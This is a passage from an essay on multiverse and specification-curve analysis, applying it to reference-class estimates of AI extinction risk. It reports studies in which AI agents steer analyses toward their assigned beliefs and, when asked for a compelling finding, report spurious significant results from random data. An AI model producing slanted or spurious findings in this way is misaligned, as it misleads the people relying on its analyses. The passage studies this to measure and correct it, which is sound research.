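Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a similar method called the specification curve. It plots every estimate from lowest to highest, with marks underneath to show which options produced each one. If all the low estimates share an option, its marks bunch together on the left. The method also includes a test of the whole curve, as Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines. For instance, it can test whether the median estimate is further from zero than we would expect if there were no effect in any version. Estimates of AI risk have no such null hypothesis, so only the plot can be used for them.

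### Many analysts, one set of data

Researchers have also tested how much analytic choices affect results by giving many teams the same data. In the best-known case, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another study, 73 teams' estimates of how immigration affects support for the welfare state also varied substantially.

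Some of this variation came from teams answering different questions. For example, asking whether darker-skinned players get more red cards is different from asking whether they get more for the same fouls. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, cite Auspurg and Brüderl, who reanalysed the football study and found much less disagreement among the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

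The immigration study also found that teams' conclusions varied with their views on immigration. Among the 42 teams with clear views, pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration raised support for welfare, while anti-immigration teams tended to find that it lowered support. The two groups' estimates of the change in support for each percentage point of immigration differed by 2.8 points on average.

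Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, reproduced most of this gap with AI agents. They gave each agent a short description of its beliefs about immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not tell it to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between the two sides was 2.0 points, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

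The agents' logs show how the gap arose. In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. Early on, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent each found a small negative effect. The first took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the second suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them. The two sides' results diverged over the ten rounds, and the gap widened further when each agent chose which model to report. Even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, the two sides differed by 0.8 points.

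Few of the reports contained obvious mistakes. An AI reviewer from a different developer passed 86% of them, and most of the human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. But the human reviewers often disagreed, and they saw only a summary of each analysis. "Defensible" here means that a reader of a published paper would probably not object.

Bertran and colleagues ran a similar experiment 4,946 times on three datasets, including the football data, and told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs. Among the rest, the share of agents that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical description and the most eager one. That comparison exaggerates the effect of belief alone, because the most eager agents were told to look for supporting results.

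### Replaying the analyst

AI agents also tend to find effects in random data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data containing no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Simmons and colleagues had reached a false-positive rate of 61% by leaving four choices open.

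Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They take the rate at which it does so when the result looks at least as good as the one it reported, and divide that by the overall rate. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times this ratio. If the data made no difference to the choice, the ratio is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. With a ratio of 2.4, a p-value of 3% becomes about 7%. In simulations, the correction brought false positives down to nearly 5%.

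This comes close to testing whether an analyst would have kept a reference class if it had given a different answer. Freitas-Groff can't choose again without knowing what happened to the mammoths, but we could ask an AI agent to choose a reference class for AGI, then rerun it with different extinction rates in the source material and see whether it chooses a different class. The agent might recognise the false figures, since it has probably read about the mammoths too. Bertran and colleagues found that agents often gave the published conclusion of the football study before they had opened the data.

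### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also proposed a number to describe how unusual a reported result is among the results that other defensible analyses would have given. They call it the m-value, for multiverse value. If *t* is the reported result, then

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ *t*) and (share with results ≥ *t*).

If 2% of defensible analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 4%. Doubling the smaller share allows for results that are unusually high or unusually low. Someone who predicted the direction in advance can leave out the doubling. An m-value compares the reported result with those from other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares it with results the same analysis might give on new data.

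To calculate m-values for the immigration study, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses from agents described as pro-immigration, anti-immigration or neutral. The whole set cost about $100 to produce. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of all the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

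They then compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this set. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% would have had one below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among analyses with significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It may be, but a team could also get an extreme result by using a method the agents seldom tried. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that appeared nowhere in the agents' set. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with another company's AI, the two versions agreed in 93% of cases on whether a human analysis fell below 0.05. The choice of AI therefore mattered little, but the comparison also depends on the mix of beliefs chosen for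 the agents. A set made entirely by pro-immigration agents would make negative results look more unusual.

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value depends on its "declared reference class". Anyone calculating an m-value has to choose which analyses to compare a result with, just as the insurer had to choose a class of drivers.

### A multiverse of six estimates

Freitas-Groff's fifty-year table provides enough data for a small multiverse analysis of AI risk. An analyst might accept three of its reference classes and either mean.

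| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 13 |
| Known extinction risks | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 15 |
| Past inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 1.4 |

The highest estimate is about 18,000 times the lowest. Switching between the arithmetic and geometric mean changes the estimate by a factor of 1.4 to 15. Changing the reference class changes it by a factor of up to 1,200 with the arithmetic mean and up to 7,600 with the geometric mean.

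The median of the six is about 1.7%, halfway between 0.524% and 2.78%, or 1.2% if the halfway point is taken on a logarithmic scale. This choice is a smaller fork than the choice of which classes to include.

| Classes included | Estimates | Median | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 1.7% | 18,000 |
| Without known extinction risks | 4 | 3.4% | 13 |
| Without new species | 4 | 1.4% | 11,000 |
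| Without past inventions | 4 | 0.26% | 18,000 |
| All three, plus AI incidents and product defects | 10 | 0.33% | 18,000 |

An analyst who thinks asteroids have nothing to do with AI can drop the known extinction risks, which doubles the median and reduces the range from a factor of 18,000 to a factor of 13. An analyst who prefers a low number can drop past inventions instead and get 0.26%. Both could truthfully say that they had reported every defensible estimate, so analysts can still shop for a result by choosing which reference classes to include in the multiverse.

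The m-value doesn't help with so few estimates. Only one of the six is as high as 6.69%, so its m-value is 2 × 1/6, or 0.33. The lowest estimate has the same m-value, and no estimate in a set of six can have a smaller one. A set needs at least forty estimates for its most extreme one to have an m-value of 0.05. An estimate of 6.7% from outside the set would have an m-value of zero because none of the six is that high, even though 6.7% and 6.69% are practically the same.

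Adding more combinations would solve the arithmetic problem. The larger problem is that the m-value is calculated as if the listed analyses were a fair sample of what reasonable analysts would do, and these six are just the rows one economist thought of, each combined with two kinds of average.

### Which estimates belong together

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn that researchers often treat choices as arbitrary when they are not. If one method is better, running both adds error and makes the result look more uncertain than it is. They sort choices into three types. In a type E choice, the options are equivalent, so a multiverse should include them all. In a type N choice, the options are not equivalent, and mixing them is a mistake. In a type U choice, the researcher can't tell whether they are equivalent, and a multiverse that includes such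 a choice should be openly exploratory.

Short and colleagues give an example from memory and attention tests. Some researchers score people by the share of answers they get right, and others by a measure that corrects for a habit of saying yes. Reviewers accept both scores, but the scores measure different things, so someone studying one ability shouldn't put them in the same multiverse.

The two means in the example above have the same problem. A government deciding how much to spend needs the arithmetic mean, so for that purpose the choice of mean is type N. The analysis should therefore drop the estimates that use the geometric mean. Three estimates remain, with a median of 3.9%, and the highest is still 1,200 times the lowest.

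Extinction and takeover are not equivalent either, and combining them would mix answers to two different questions. The choice of reference class is type U for most people. Someone sure that AGI belongs with new species would not need a multiverse, and anyone sure that asteroids are irrelevant would leave them out.

A list of options can also miss the choices that matter. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), Bertran and colleagues tried to classify their agents' decisions under fixed headings, and about a third of 1,120 decisions didn't fit. One of the unlisted decisions changed a conclusion. Few people listing the forks in Freitas-Groff's study would think to include how the spreadsheet treats the collapse of the vacuum of space, though that choice has an enormous effect on one of the averages.

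### What a multiverse is for

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, one of whom helped to invent the method, distinguish three uses for it. A critic can use a multiverse to show that a published result could easily have been different, as Steegen and colleagues did. A researcher can use one to persuade, as Rohrer had done by showing that hardly any way of analysing the data linked birth order to traits such as risk-taking. A researcher can also use one to find out what is true, which the three consider the most doubtful use.

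A multiverse analysis fails to persuade people who disagree about which analyses it should include. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets on teenagers and concluded that digital technology had little connection to their well-being. Twenge and colleagues objected to some of the choices, ran their own curve on the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media and girls' well-being.

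In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman argues that people who can't agree on a single analysis are no more likely to agree on a multiverse. She thinks this problem will become more pressing because anyone can now have an AI agent generate a multiverse from a paper. She considers a multiverse useful for admitting uncertainty but doesn't think it should be used to avoid a hard decision about theory.

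This applies strongly to AI risk, because if the sceptics and the worried forecasters couldn't agree on a reference class, they probably couldn't agree on how many of each side's estimates to include in a table.

### No natural weights

The number of rows matters because a median counts every row equally. Suppose someone divides the known extinction risks into natural and man-made ones, and each half gives the same two estimates as before. There are now eight estimates instead of six, and the median falls from 1.7% to 0.26% without any new evidence about AI. Dividing inventions into weapons and medicines would raise the median instead.

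A result may be common in a multiverse only because many of the analyses are nearly identical. Rohrer and colleagues describe the temptation to treat the most common result as the most likely one, which would be reasonable if someone had drawn the analyses at random from a group in which each was equally likely to be right.

Short and colleagues recommend reading a multiverse as a set of possibilities instead. Each result follows if a certain set of choices is right, and how often it appears is not evidence that they are. For someone who accepts all three classes and both means, the six estimates then put the prior between 0.0004% and 6.7%. Dividing a class in two doesn't change the ends of this range. But a single bad analysis can widen the range to include its result, however extreme, so it matters even more which analyses to exclude. Rohrer and colleagues add that most readers find such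 a range unsatisfying and will look for the most common result anyway.

The guide by Short and colleagues sets out a procedure that addresses some of the other objections. Researchers first collect options for the analysis from a literature review, a panel of experts, or independent teams that each name the analysis they would choose. They keep only combinations of options that could pass peer review as the sole analysis in a paper, and give a reason for each one they remove. If they want to estimate one particular quantity, they also check that the remaining analyses are equivalent for that purpose. They then preregister the whole list, so nobody can drop an analysis after seeing its result.

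The Forecasting Research Institute could have asked each of its eleven AI risk sceptics and eleven worried participants to name one reference class, one rule for counting cases and one way of averaging, before anyone calculated an estimate. Participants would still have known roughly which classes gave high estimates, but no single person would have controlled the list of options, and readers could have seen which choices each side made. The median estimate would still have depended on how many people from each side the institute invited.

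Readers may also dismiss any result that doesn't hold up in every analysis. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to run 62,409 versions of the analyses in 324 finance papers. When a paper claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of only 25% of the versions found an effect in that direction with a p-value below 0.1. The agents had to rebuild most of the data themselves and reproduced only 42% of the original estimates, so their errors may explain some of the failures. Among the claims they could reproduce, the average was 41%.

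A real effect can lose significance when an analysis adds noise or measures something slightly different, so Gao and Xiao don't conclude that most of the papers are wrong. If journals required a result to hold in every version of the analysis, researchers might report only the checks they passed. A lower number from another reference class likewise doesn't make an AI risk estimate worthless.

### Finding the disagreements that matter

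Gao and Xiao also looked for single choices that decided the result. In 16% of the papers, the claim held in at least half of the versions under one option and in no more than a tenth under another. Where any choice made a difference, the most influential one was most often the definition of the outcome, so a critic can check that first.

On a logarithmic scale, the choice of reference class accounts for about 92% of the variance among the six AI estimates. If we exclude the estimates based on known extinction risks, such as asteroids and supernovae, it accounts for only 9%, and the type of average matters much more. So whether to include those risks affects the estimates far more than the better-known choice between technology and species.

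The multiverse also shows which disagreements affect a decision. The safety programme in the earlier example was worth its cost if the risk was above 0.1%. All four estimates from new species and past inventions are above that, and both estimates from known extinction risks are below it. A government relying on these six numbers could fund the programme without choosing between species and inventions, or between the two means, once it had decided that known extinction risks are a poor guide to AI. It could reject the moratorium, which made sense only above 20%, without making any of these choices, because all six estimates are below 20%.

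None of this shows which estimate is right. Whether asteroids are a poor guide depends on whether an AI system would pursue survivors, and running more combinations of the same historical records can't settle that. All six estimates could also be wrong together, since they all rest on the assumption that the past frequency of some kind of event is informative about AGI. When METR compared ways of calculating time horizons, it could check which best predicted results on tasks it had held back, but there are no AGI outcomes to test these estimates against.
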